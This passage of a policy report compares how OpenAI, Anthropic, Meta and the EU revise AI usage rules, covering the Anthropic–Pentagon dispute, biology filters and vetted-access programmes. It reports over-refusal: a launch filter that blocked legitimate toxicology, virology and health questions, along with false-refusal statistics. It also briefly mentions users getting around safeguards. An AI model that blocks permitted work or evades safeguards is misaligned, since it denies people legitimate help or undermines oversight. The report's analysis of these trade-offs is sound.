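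| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic | 31 days | Named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; added a section on computer attacks; narrowed the ban on political content | New model abilities, user feedback, product changes and regulation; nothing specific on weapons |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | None | Replaced separate rules with one set for all products | A universal set of policies |
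| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | 35 days | Extended the weapons section to software and drones; added rules for machines; dropped the ban on personalised voter targeting | New model abilities, customer feedback and observed misuse |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | 30 days | Required approval for law enforcement and national security uses; set out limits on training other models | Mostly clarification of existing rules |

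### OpenAI's revisions

In its early years OpenAI controlled use mainly by approving applications one at a time. According to its log, OpenAI had detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a procedure called App Review a year later. From October 2022 developers could launch a product without waiting for approval. The following month OpenAI stopped asking them to register and relied on automated and manual monitoring. In export control terms, it moved from individual licences to a general permission with checks afterwards.

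The best-known revision came on 10 January 2024. Until then, the policy's list of activities with a high risk of physical harm had included both weapons development and "military and warfare". OpenAI replaced this with a rule against users harming themselves or others, which gave developing or using weapons as an example but didn't mention the military. In the log, OpenAI describes the update only as clearer and more specific to each service. The news site The Intercept reported the omission two days later. OpenAI then explained that it wanted principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect widely used software from attack.

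There is a good case for the change. The old wording excluded a whole kind of customer, so an army hospital that wanted to summarise patient records was treated the same as a unit that wanted help choosing targets. The new wording excluded a kind of harm instead, but it left the many tasks between those two, such as planning supplies for a combat unit, to OpenAI's interpretation. The company announced the revision as an improvement in clarity, and customers who relied on the log would not have learned that a prohibition had been removed.

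The October 2025 rewrite shows the opposite problem, in which people mistake new wording for a new restriction. OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all its products and reworded the clause on legal and medical advice. Some lawyers celebrated the new clause as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the change was mostly in wording, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked.

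OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) again presents the revision largely as clarification, but some of the new wording reflects changes in what the models do. The 2025 text prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas" without human review. The current text refers to "high-stakes actions" and includes transactions and submissions, which an AI agent can carry out without anyone first reading a recommendation.

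The longest addition forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or outputs to train substitutes for those models. It has little to do with dangerous uses by ordinary customers. In the policy, OpenAI gives only a safety reason, that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects the company from competitors, a purpose that Klyman found in other developers' policies in 2024, and OpenAI may have both motives.

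The same revision brought back some advance approval. Customers need OpenAI's review and approval to use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes, and businesses need it to resell direct access to the models. After four years of relying mainly on monitoring, OpenAI now has something close to a licensing system for the customers whose uses it finds hardest to judge from individual requests.

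### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The first took effect in September 2023, two followed in June 2024, and the others came in September 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic revises the policy yearly in response to new capabilities and customers' feedback, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company emails customers when the policy changes.

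Anthropic has narrowed its restriction on political content twice. The June 2024 policy prohibited lobbying officials and promoting any candidate, party or political position. In its August 2025 notice, Anthropic said that approach had been appropriate when nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect elections, but acknowledged complaints that it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. The September 2025 version prohibited deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters. Rijo compared that version with the current one and found that the separate ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" is gone. A campaign may now use Claude to write to voters individually if the messages are honest and the campaign obeys privacy law.

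This is the closest thing to a delisting in either policy. Anthropic started with a broad ban while the risk was uncertain, listened to the people the ban inconvenienced, and then relaxed it. But it published no figures on how much legitimate work the ban had stopped or how much deception it had prevented. When US officials delisted *Brucella*, they at least described the vaccine trials that the rules had blocked and published responses to the objections.

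**Weapons.** The 2024 version had a general weapons ban, and the September 2025 version added a specific ban on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic's notice of the revision did not mention this change, which The Verge found by comparing the two texts and reported in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. The likely background is the stronger safeguards against weapons development that Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, as *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) recounts.

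OpenAI loosened a military restriction and Anthropic tightened a weapons restriction, but neither company mentioned the change in its summary. Anthropic's omission probably did little harm, since the old clause already covered such weapons. It would matter more to a toxicology company that read only the summary and did not know that its field had received closer attention.

Anthropic announced the 2026 weapons changes, citing misuse in weapons development that it had seen over the previous year. The new text drops "high-yield" from the explosives clause, which now covers any explosive device. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the other main additions, which cover software and components for weapons, such as targeting and fire control, and mounting weapons on drones.

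When Anthropic added a section on computer attacks to its usage policy in 2025, it also published examples of forbidden uses of agents in a separate help article, which it can change without revising the policy. By November 2026, the policy itself made customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems. Cornelißen points out that a customer cannot excuse a breach by saying the agent acted on its own.

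The 2026 text also has rules for equipment that Claude controls without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and it must hold a safe state if the connection fails. Limits such as those on speed, temperature and dose must come from a controller independent of the model. The rules apply to six kinds of physical action, including releasing, mixing or dispensing hazardous chemical or biological materials at levels that could injure someone. Automated laboratory work with harmless materials in enclosed instruments is exempt. These rules work more like a conventional control because they depend on what the equipment can do and what it contains. An operator of a remote laboratory could check most of these conditions without guessing at a customer's purpose.

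**High-risk uses.** Anthropic allows some uses only with human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. The 2024 list had seven categories, from law to journalism. The 2026 list drops journalism and has 11 narrower areas, with specific examples such as ranking job applicants or setting a patient's place on a waiting list. Anthropic no longer requires human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic maintains that the duties have not changed. The two basic duties are the same, but neither now applies under this list to a publisher that automates news articles.

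### When is a revision only a clarification?

Both companies describe most of their revisions as clarifications, and some are. Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns, for example, collects rules that had been scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Even so, Cornelißen warns businesses that a customer or a legal department can hold them to a rule now that it is in the text.

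The change to the rules on police use is harder to describe as a clarification. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited every official law enforcement use except back-office work and analysing data to find missing people. In 2025 it rewrote this section to make it easier to follow and said that the update did "not change what is allowed or prohibited". The current policy instead names particular prohibited uses, such as recommending whom to arrest or charge. A police use that nobody had thought of, which the 2024 wording prohibited, is now allowed unless it fits one of the named prohibitions, which include a broad one on applications that impair civil liberties. Anthropic may always have interpreted the old text this way, but customers could not have known that.

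A change in wording lets Anthropic restrict any customer's account if it suspects that the customer "may have violated" the policy, where previously it had to learn that a violation had occurred. Rijo notes that the company also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. Acting on suspicion makes sense for chemical and biological weapons, where waiting for proof could be disastrous. But it also means that a graduate student whose questions about toxins look odd could have their account restricted before anyone has established a violation. The policy partly addresses this by stating that a blocked response does not in itself indicate a violation.

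A month's notice is enough for a company to add a line telling users they are talking to an AI, but it may be too short for one that has to fit an independent safety controller to a robot. CWC members get 180 days' notice of a change to the schedules. In the US select agent process, regulators also publish a draft and answer comments on it before issuing the final text. Neither AI company did this, which is a bigger difference than the length of notice. Anthropic says it will keep working with policymakers, experts and civil society on the policy, but the notices do not name those it consulted or describe their advice.

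### Exceptions in government contracts

A public usage policy may not contain all the rules that apply to a government customer. Anthropic's policy has an exception that lets the company tailor restrictions by contract. The wording of that exception is identical in the June 2024 and November 2026 versions, although almost everything around it has changed.

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that some US agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it. Without an exception, Anthropic's general ban on tracking people without their consent would have ruled out much intelligence work. Its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious hacking still applied to these agencies.

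OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners, including some outside government. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. National security customers must also follow OpenAI's published principles, which it added to its usage policy in November 2026. The principles call for human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and restrict the use of OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance.

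Negotiated permissions also outlast revisions. Under OpenAI's November 2026 notice, existing agreements continue to apply, including anything they expressly permit. If a company tightens its public policy, a customer may therefore keep an earlier written permission until the contract ends or the parties change it. This protects a customer that has built a system around the old terms, but it also means outsiders cannot tell from the public text which rules apply to the most powerful users.

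### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 a public conflict arose over a contract exception. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

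Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the main events from the later court opinion:

- In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
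- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government normally uses that label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. In this case, the department could use the label to remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using Claude for defence work.

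The department argued that it should be able to put a product it had bought to any lawful use, and that a private company should not decide which military operations could go ahead. It also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

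If the department meant what it said, the two sides disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases, not about any planned operation. For example, people could dispute whether a ban on "autonomous" weapons covers a missile defence system that has seconds to react, and the department did not want to argue about that with a supplier. Anthropic also had a reason to hold its position, because a new statute or a new legal opinion inside the government could widen what "any lawful use" allowed without any change to the contract's text.

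Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other power, which comes from a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

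The Washington majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered authorised. A company that hosts or updates a model can retrain it to restrict a use even if the contract allows that use, and the court accepted that a military customer may treat this continuing control as a security risk. The ruling could discourage other suppliers from insisting on restrictions, since the ability to enforce a restriction now counts as a reason to exclude a supplier.

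Anthropic said after the ruling that it disagreed and was considering further review. In September, the department announced that it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir. The two judgments concern different powers, so neither cancels the other, and the one Anthropic lost is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

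OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. It accepted a term allowing all lawful purposes, but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The two companies' stated limits were closer than the department's treatment of them suggests. Anthropic's position was weaker because the department could turn to a competitor.

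Anthropic has not softened its public rules since the dispute. Its November 2026 policy is more explicit about targeting and fire control software than the version in force when the dispute began. But the contract exception is unchanged, so the company could still agree to different terms with a government.

### Models that people have already downloaded

An open-weight developer has none of this continuing control. A person who downloads a model may use it under the licence attached to that version. If the developer later releases a new model under a stricter licence, the earlier permission normally continues for anyone who keeps to its terms. Removing the official download of the old model would achieve little, because other people may have copied, adapted and passed on the files with the original licence.

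Some early licences included an update clause to deal with this. The BLOOM licence, and the version of it that accompanied Stable Diffusion, required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". The licensor also reserved the right to restrict use remotely and to update the model electronically.

The clause refers to the latest model, not the latest list of forbidden uses, so a new prohibition would reach users only if the developer also released a new model under new terms. "Reasonable efforts" is also vague, and a scientist who needs the old version to reproduce an experiment could plausibly argue that switching is unreasonable. Finally, a developer cannot remotely restrict a model running on a computer it has no connection to.

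Users may also prefer the old version. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, although its licence contained the update clause. They mostly cared about image quality and artistic freedom, but someone who wants to avoid a new safeguard can do the same.

There are also good reasons not to strengthen such clauses. A company that builds a product on a model needs to know that the terms will not change after it has invested. If a developer could add any prohibition to a model already in use, cautious businesses would choose a model without that risk. Because fixed terms are part of what makes an open-weight model useful, the developer's one good opportunity to choose the restrictions is before release.

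### Meta's terms from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta has revised its terms by issuing a new licence with each main version of its Llama models. The Llama 2 licence, from July 2023, banned using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. The Llama 3 licence, from April 2024, kept that ban and required products to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". The Llama 3.1 licence, from July 2024, lifted the ban but required any model trained on Llama's outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama".

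The next version, Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, was stricter for Europeans. It included models that can process images as well as text. Meta did not license those models to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that contained them. The exclusion also applies to Llama 4, released in April 2025, whose models all process images.

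Meta also changed the wording on weapons. Llama 2's policy prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and activities subject to US arms export rules. The Llama 4 policy adds references to the two US laws on biological and chemical weapons. The addition changes little for someone who already has Llama 2, because those laws apply to people in the United States whether or not a licence mentions them.

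Each licence applies to a particular version, so a user can choose the rules by choosing the model. A developer that wants to train another model on Llama's outputs can use Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and a company in Europe can use the text models that Meta licensed there. Older models are weaker, but that matters little if an old model is good enough for the task.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 refers to a use policy on a web page, which Meta could edit. But the licence has no clause allowing Meta to change the terms for people who have already accepted them. It is therefore doubtful that an edited policy would apply to those users, who could reasonably point to the version in place when they downloaded the model.

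Meta's rules on military use show how little a later decision affects copies of a model that are already in circulation. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way to withdraw the model. A few days later, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. It could make this exception by announcing it, because a permission does not need enforcing, but the prohibition on everyone else still depended on their willingness to obey.

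### How the European Union revises its lists

The EU's AI Act sets out a procedure for changing its two lists of AI uses. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring. Annex III names high-risk uses that are legal but carry duties, including risk management and human oversight. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must consider once a year whether either list needs amending and report its findings to the European Parliament and the member states.

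Changing the prohibitions takes new legislation, which the Parliament and the member states both have to pass. For the high-risk list, the Commission can use a delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it amend parts of a law within limits the legislators have set. To add a use, it has to show two things:

1. The use falls within one of the eight areas already in Annex III, such as employment, education or law enforcement.
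2. The risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list.

Article 7 gives 11 criteria for judging that risk. They include how widely people use the system, whether it has caused harm, how far it acts on its own, and whether those affected can avoid it or reverse its decisions. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits and whether existing laws provide protection.

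The Act also lets the Commission delete a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection in the EU. The Commission amends the list by delegated act, which either the Parliament or the member states can stop by objecting within three months, extendable by another three. This is slower than a company's 30 days but gives elected politicians a chance to reject the change. The Commission's power to amend the list lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews unless the Parliament or the member states oppose it.

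Under the first condition, the Commission could not use a delegated act to add designing chemicals or altering pathogens, however dangerous the use, because none of the eight areas covers them. It would need new legislation to create a ninth area. The Act instead deals with these risks through separate duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

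The main change in 2026 came through legislation. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a package to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties, with no new prohibitions. In January 2026, sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with the chatbot Grok caused a public outcry. In May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also agreed to postpone the duties for uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027.

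The legislators agreed on a new prohibition in about four months, faster than the Commission's yearly review would have required and much faster than CDC's last review of its pathogen list. They were responding to a harm that voters could see and few people defended. A specialist warning about a chemical that nobody has yet misused would probably get less attention. The postponement shows that a use can be listed for years before any duty applies to it.

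## How do AI developers apply their lists to dual-use requests?

A usage policy describes a forbidden use in a sentence or two, which the developer then has to apply to millions of requests. In biology, developers rely heavily on automated filters, which follow more detailed rules than the public policy and can block far more than it forbids. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic opened programmes that exempt vetted scientists from some of these filters.

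### From a policy clause to a blocked request

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company treated toxicology as dual-use and sent toxicology requests made to Claude Fable 5, which it had released in June 2026, to a less capable model. If a toxicologist had asked Fable 5 that August to help plan a study of a snake venom component that lowers blood pressure, Fable 5 would probably not have answered, even though the study had nothing to do with the weapons development that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited.

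Developers take several steps to get from the policy clause to that outcome. Digital Watch's *How Anthropic trains and tests Claude for safe use* describes a team of policy experts, engineers and threat analysts who assess possible physical, psychological and societal harms, and outside experts who stress-test the results. Staff also need narrower internal categories to settle cases such as the question about venom.

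Developers then build part of the policy into the model. Klyman gives early examples. OpenAI removed some material that broke its usage policies from GPT-4's training data, and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Meta trained Llama 2 using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer. Meta did this partly to make the model less likely to assist terrorism and other crimes. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests as if they broke the policy.

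Training a model to refuse doesn't always work, so developers add classifiers. On Fable 5, these are smaller AI systems that check for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier detects either, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". If the classifier is wrong, a fallback does less harm than a flat refusal would, since the user can still get an answer, though a weaker one.

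Developers publish much less about the last two steps, in which staff review flagged conversations and act against accounts. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers in 2024. Ten gave some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons. Google reported that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy.

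Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get around Claude's safeguards, co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company also says it has blocked scientists who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic's current policy lets it restrict an account on suspicion.

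### How Anthropic writes a classifier's categories

A classifier is trained on examples produced from written rules. Anthropic's rules, which it calls a "constitution", separate allowed content from content that should trigger the safeguards. To revise the biology classifier in the summer of 2026, staff rewrote the constitution and described harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. The work took several weeks.

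The rules sort requests by how likely they are to be harmful:

| Type of request | Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | After the update of 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Blocked and sent to Opus 5 | No change |
| Dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Blocked and sent to Opus 5 | No change |
| Very likely harmless but close to dual-use (the "safety margin") | Blocked and sent to Opus 5 | Many more allowed, some still blocked |
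| Everyday health and educational questions | Often blocked | Far fewer blocked |

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch and narrowed the filter afterwards. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing it sooner benefited users in other fields, but the broad filter mostly disadvantaged biologists.

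Anthropic had described a narrower aim a year earlier, in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4. It told TIME that it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. The newer model's greater ability in biology may justify the wider block. But the usage policy did not ban virology or toxicology in the meantime, so customers could not have learned about the block by reading it.

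Anthropic says it regularly updates both its policy and its classifiers in response to how people use its models. Customers can read each new policy but not the classifier's rules. The August announcement lists some blocked fields and describes the purpose of the biology constitution but does not reproduce it, so a laboratory has to learn by trial and error exactly which requests are blocked.

Developers also need examples of each category to build filters for it. Klyman points out that a filter for content that glorifies violence requires different data from a filter for malware, and that developers have little data for uses that few policies prohibit. A developer can quickly add a clause prohibiting a use without having a filter that recognises it.

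### How often do filters block harmless requests?

Published error rates are scarce. The clearest is for Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering method that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) reports that the method wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries.

If 0.5% of harmless requests are wrongly refused, a million harmless requests would produce 5,000 wrong refusals. If an attacker sent one more request, staff who reviewed every flag would read about 5,000 harmless conversations to find it. A flag is therefore weak evidence against any one user, and a company that suspended accounts on flags alone would mostly suspend the wrong people.

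Anthropic reported that, in its tests, the August update for Fable 5 reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company did not publish the starting rate or the proportion of the remaining fallbacks that were mistakes. The 85% figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. It shows that the first filter was very broad, but not how accurate the updated one is.

Any such rate depends on what counts as a mistake. When Fable 5 passes a vaccine developer's virology question to Opus 5, Anthropic would not count this as a false positive, because the filter worked as intended. The vaccine developer has still lost access to the better model for legitimate work. An AI developer could therefore publish a low error rate even if its filter blocks most of what a professional virologist asks.

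Another way to estimate how much performance users lose to the filters is to compare scores with and without them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes this possible because Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, which is for everyone, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The average loss is only 0.7 percentage points, but biologists could lose much more if few of the tasks involve restricted biology.

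### The same question from two people

Better classifiers will not remove the main difficulty, which is that the harm from a request depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this and an attacker might too, and the text of the question is the same in both cases.

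Much medical research involves dangerous material. Anthropic mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Attackers can therefore present a harmful task as ordinary research. Anthropic cites a 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. Such states could employ people who know what a real research question sounds like.

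A model can look for clues to the user's purpose in the conversation, but the user supplies all of them. Wybitul argues that this makes the clues untrustworthy, and that training a model to be more careful cannot fix the problem. The developer needs information from outside the conversation that is hard to fake. Even an exporter applying a catch-all control usually has a delivery address and a company to check.

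### Programmes for vetted organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by checking who the customer is as well as what they ask. OpenAI acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and described plans for a less restricted service for select institutions. It later opened separate access routes for its ordinary models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. The table draws on OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, and Anthropic's pages on Mythos and its biology safeguards.

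| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for biology work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, worldwide since 11 September 2026 | The specialised life sciences model |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind, with access costs covered for vetted developers |
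| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

For its ordinary models, OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. The customer may then use the service only for the research in its approved application. Permitted subjects range from vaccine development to quality assurance and supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have:

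- misconduct policies and a way to report concerns, such as anonymous reporting;
- controls against misuse by their own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who oversees access to the programme and watches for insider threats.

The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI relies largely on what the customer declares about itself and any further documents OpenAI requests, whereas the select agent programme uses FBI assessments.

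OpenAI set a similar standard when it launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. It reserved access for organisations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In support of its biodefence programme, OpenAI further argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that advanced AI should give an advantage to the institutions that prevent and detect biological threats. On this view, blocking everyone equally is not neutral, because it slows the people who build diagnostics and early warning systems.

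Anthropic took longer to offer biologists its strongest models. On 27 August 2026, it announced that it was setting up access to Mythos-class models in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. In the same announcement, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. These did not lift the block, so recipients could still use only the weaker Opus-class models for biology. By November, Mythos 5.2 was open to vetted life scientists through the verification programme.

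Computer security has a more developed version of the same idea. Ordinary Claude models block most security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, so that a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. Anthropic's published description of the biology programme doesn't mention levels.

Little is known about the size of the biology programmes. Anthropic mentioned its "first participants" without saying how many there were, and OpenAI's application page doesn't show the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. For comparison, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its access scheme for organisations that protect critical software, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

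Results are equally hard to judge, because neither company's programme pages report what approved scientists have achieved or whether anyone has misused the access. Anthropic does publish test scores for designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. For this task, an Opus model with looser safeguards might therefore give a scientist most of what Mythos offers. Better scores do not guarantee medicines, and Axios noted in April that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed a phase 3 trial.

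### Matching credentials to content

Wybitul's 2025 proposal is more precise than admitting an organisation to a programme. It would link each kind of sensitive content to a particular credential:

1. Experts divide a field into categories by subject and risk.
2. For each category, the developer chooses the proof that a user must provide.
3. A classifier checks which category the model's answer belongs to.
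4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains how to get access. In doubtful cases, it could answer but keep a fuller record, or hold the answer for review.

In pathogen biology, for instance, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. Standard gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul expects most content to remain freely available.

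The control lists offer some help with the first step. Wybitul cites the precursors in the CWC schedules as evidence that experts can divide a danger into parts and control each one. But the schedules divide the danger into substances, while a developer would have to divide knowledge, such as how to obtain, grow or purify an organism. Some of that knowledge may be essential to both harmless and harmful work.

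Developers could enforce the categories in several ways. They could train a separate model for each level of access, which is secure but would mean maintaining perhaps dozens of models. They could try to confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of one model, but nobody has yet shown that this works for this purpose. Or they could use classifiers like those already in use. Anthropic's 2026 arrangement is closest to the last option. It applies different safeguards to one underlying model, but grants access by programme instead of checking a credential against each category.

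Wybitul argues that the system would be a clear improvement wherever developers already refuse. A scientist whom the filter blocks today could either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer, so nobody would lose access. The argument is persuasive about usefulness. For safety, it depends on verification being strict enough to keep out almost all attackers, because any who passed could get answers that developers now refuse to give.

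Asking for credentials where models now answer freely is harder to defend, because honest users would lose unrestricted access. Wybitul supports it for pathogen biology, citing a study in which leading models showed more practical knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and thinks developers would probably accept the inconvenience.

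The 0.85% is an average over all users, including programmers and students who never ask about pathogens. For a microbiologist, the filter could affect most of a working day. The launch of Fable 5 gave a rough indication of how people react to such a broad filter. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Wybitul's system would have given blocked users a way to qualify for access, which might have softened the reaction.

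### Researchers who test the safeguards

Strict enforcement can stop safety researchers as well as scientists who use AI for biology. Safety researchers break the usage policy when they deliberately send a model forbidden requests to test its safeguards. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers comprehensive exemptions. A company could suspend a researcher's account for doing the same thing as an attacker, and this risk discourages independent testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases.

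That finding dates from 2024, and developers have since opened some narrower routes. By May 2025 Anthropic was paying people who reported ways to defeat all of a model's safeguards at once. It had paid one researcher $25,000 and fixed the flaw that person reported, according to TIME. The security and biology programmes of 2026 also let approved users do work that the ordinary filters block.

None of these routes is a general exemption. A reward scheme pays for flaws the company wants to know about, and the biology programmes are for people who use the models rather than people who study their failures. OpenAI's list of approved uses includes "biosafety, biosecurity, and responsible-research activities", which could cover some testing if the applicant described it in advance, but an independent researcher would struggle to meet the requirement for an organisational affiliation.

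### Privacy, unequal access and small laboratories

Verification links a person's real identity to their questions. Wybitul acknowledges that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy rules and tools that let a company study patterns of use without exposing individuals. A drug company's questions may themselves reveal an unpublished compound.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It plans to offer an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on records kept in the customer's own systems. Anthropic would then not need to store the questions, which would answer much of the objection. In the meantime, certain security customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them for Mythos 5.2, but the company's notice does not mention a similar exception for biologists.

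Access may also depend on where a scientist works. Not every country issues the biosafety certificates that Wybitul's system would rely on, and a computational biologist who never enters a laboratory may have no reason to hold one. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people individually until a better route exists. That would help, but it is slow and gives the company more discretion. OpenAI's decision to open GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide partly addresses the problem. Governments can still narrow access. After Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the US government approved.

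The burden on small laboratories is the most practical objection. A pharmaceutical company already has a security department that can review access and run background checks. A start-up with five scientists would have to give one of them the job and would find it difficult to separate duties among so few people. OpenAI also requires customers to cover its losses if someone uses their access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. The clause includes no upper limit and exempts only government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to it.

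These demands exist because a credential proves training or employment but not good intentions, as the 1995 plague case showed. Controls inside an organisation can catch a dishonest colleague or a stolen password that an initial credential check would miss.

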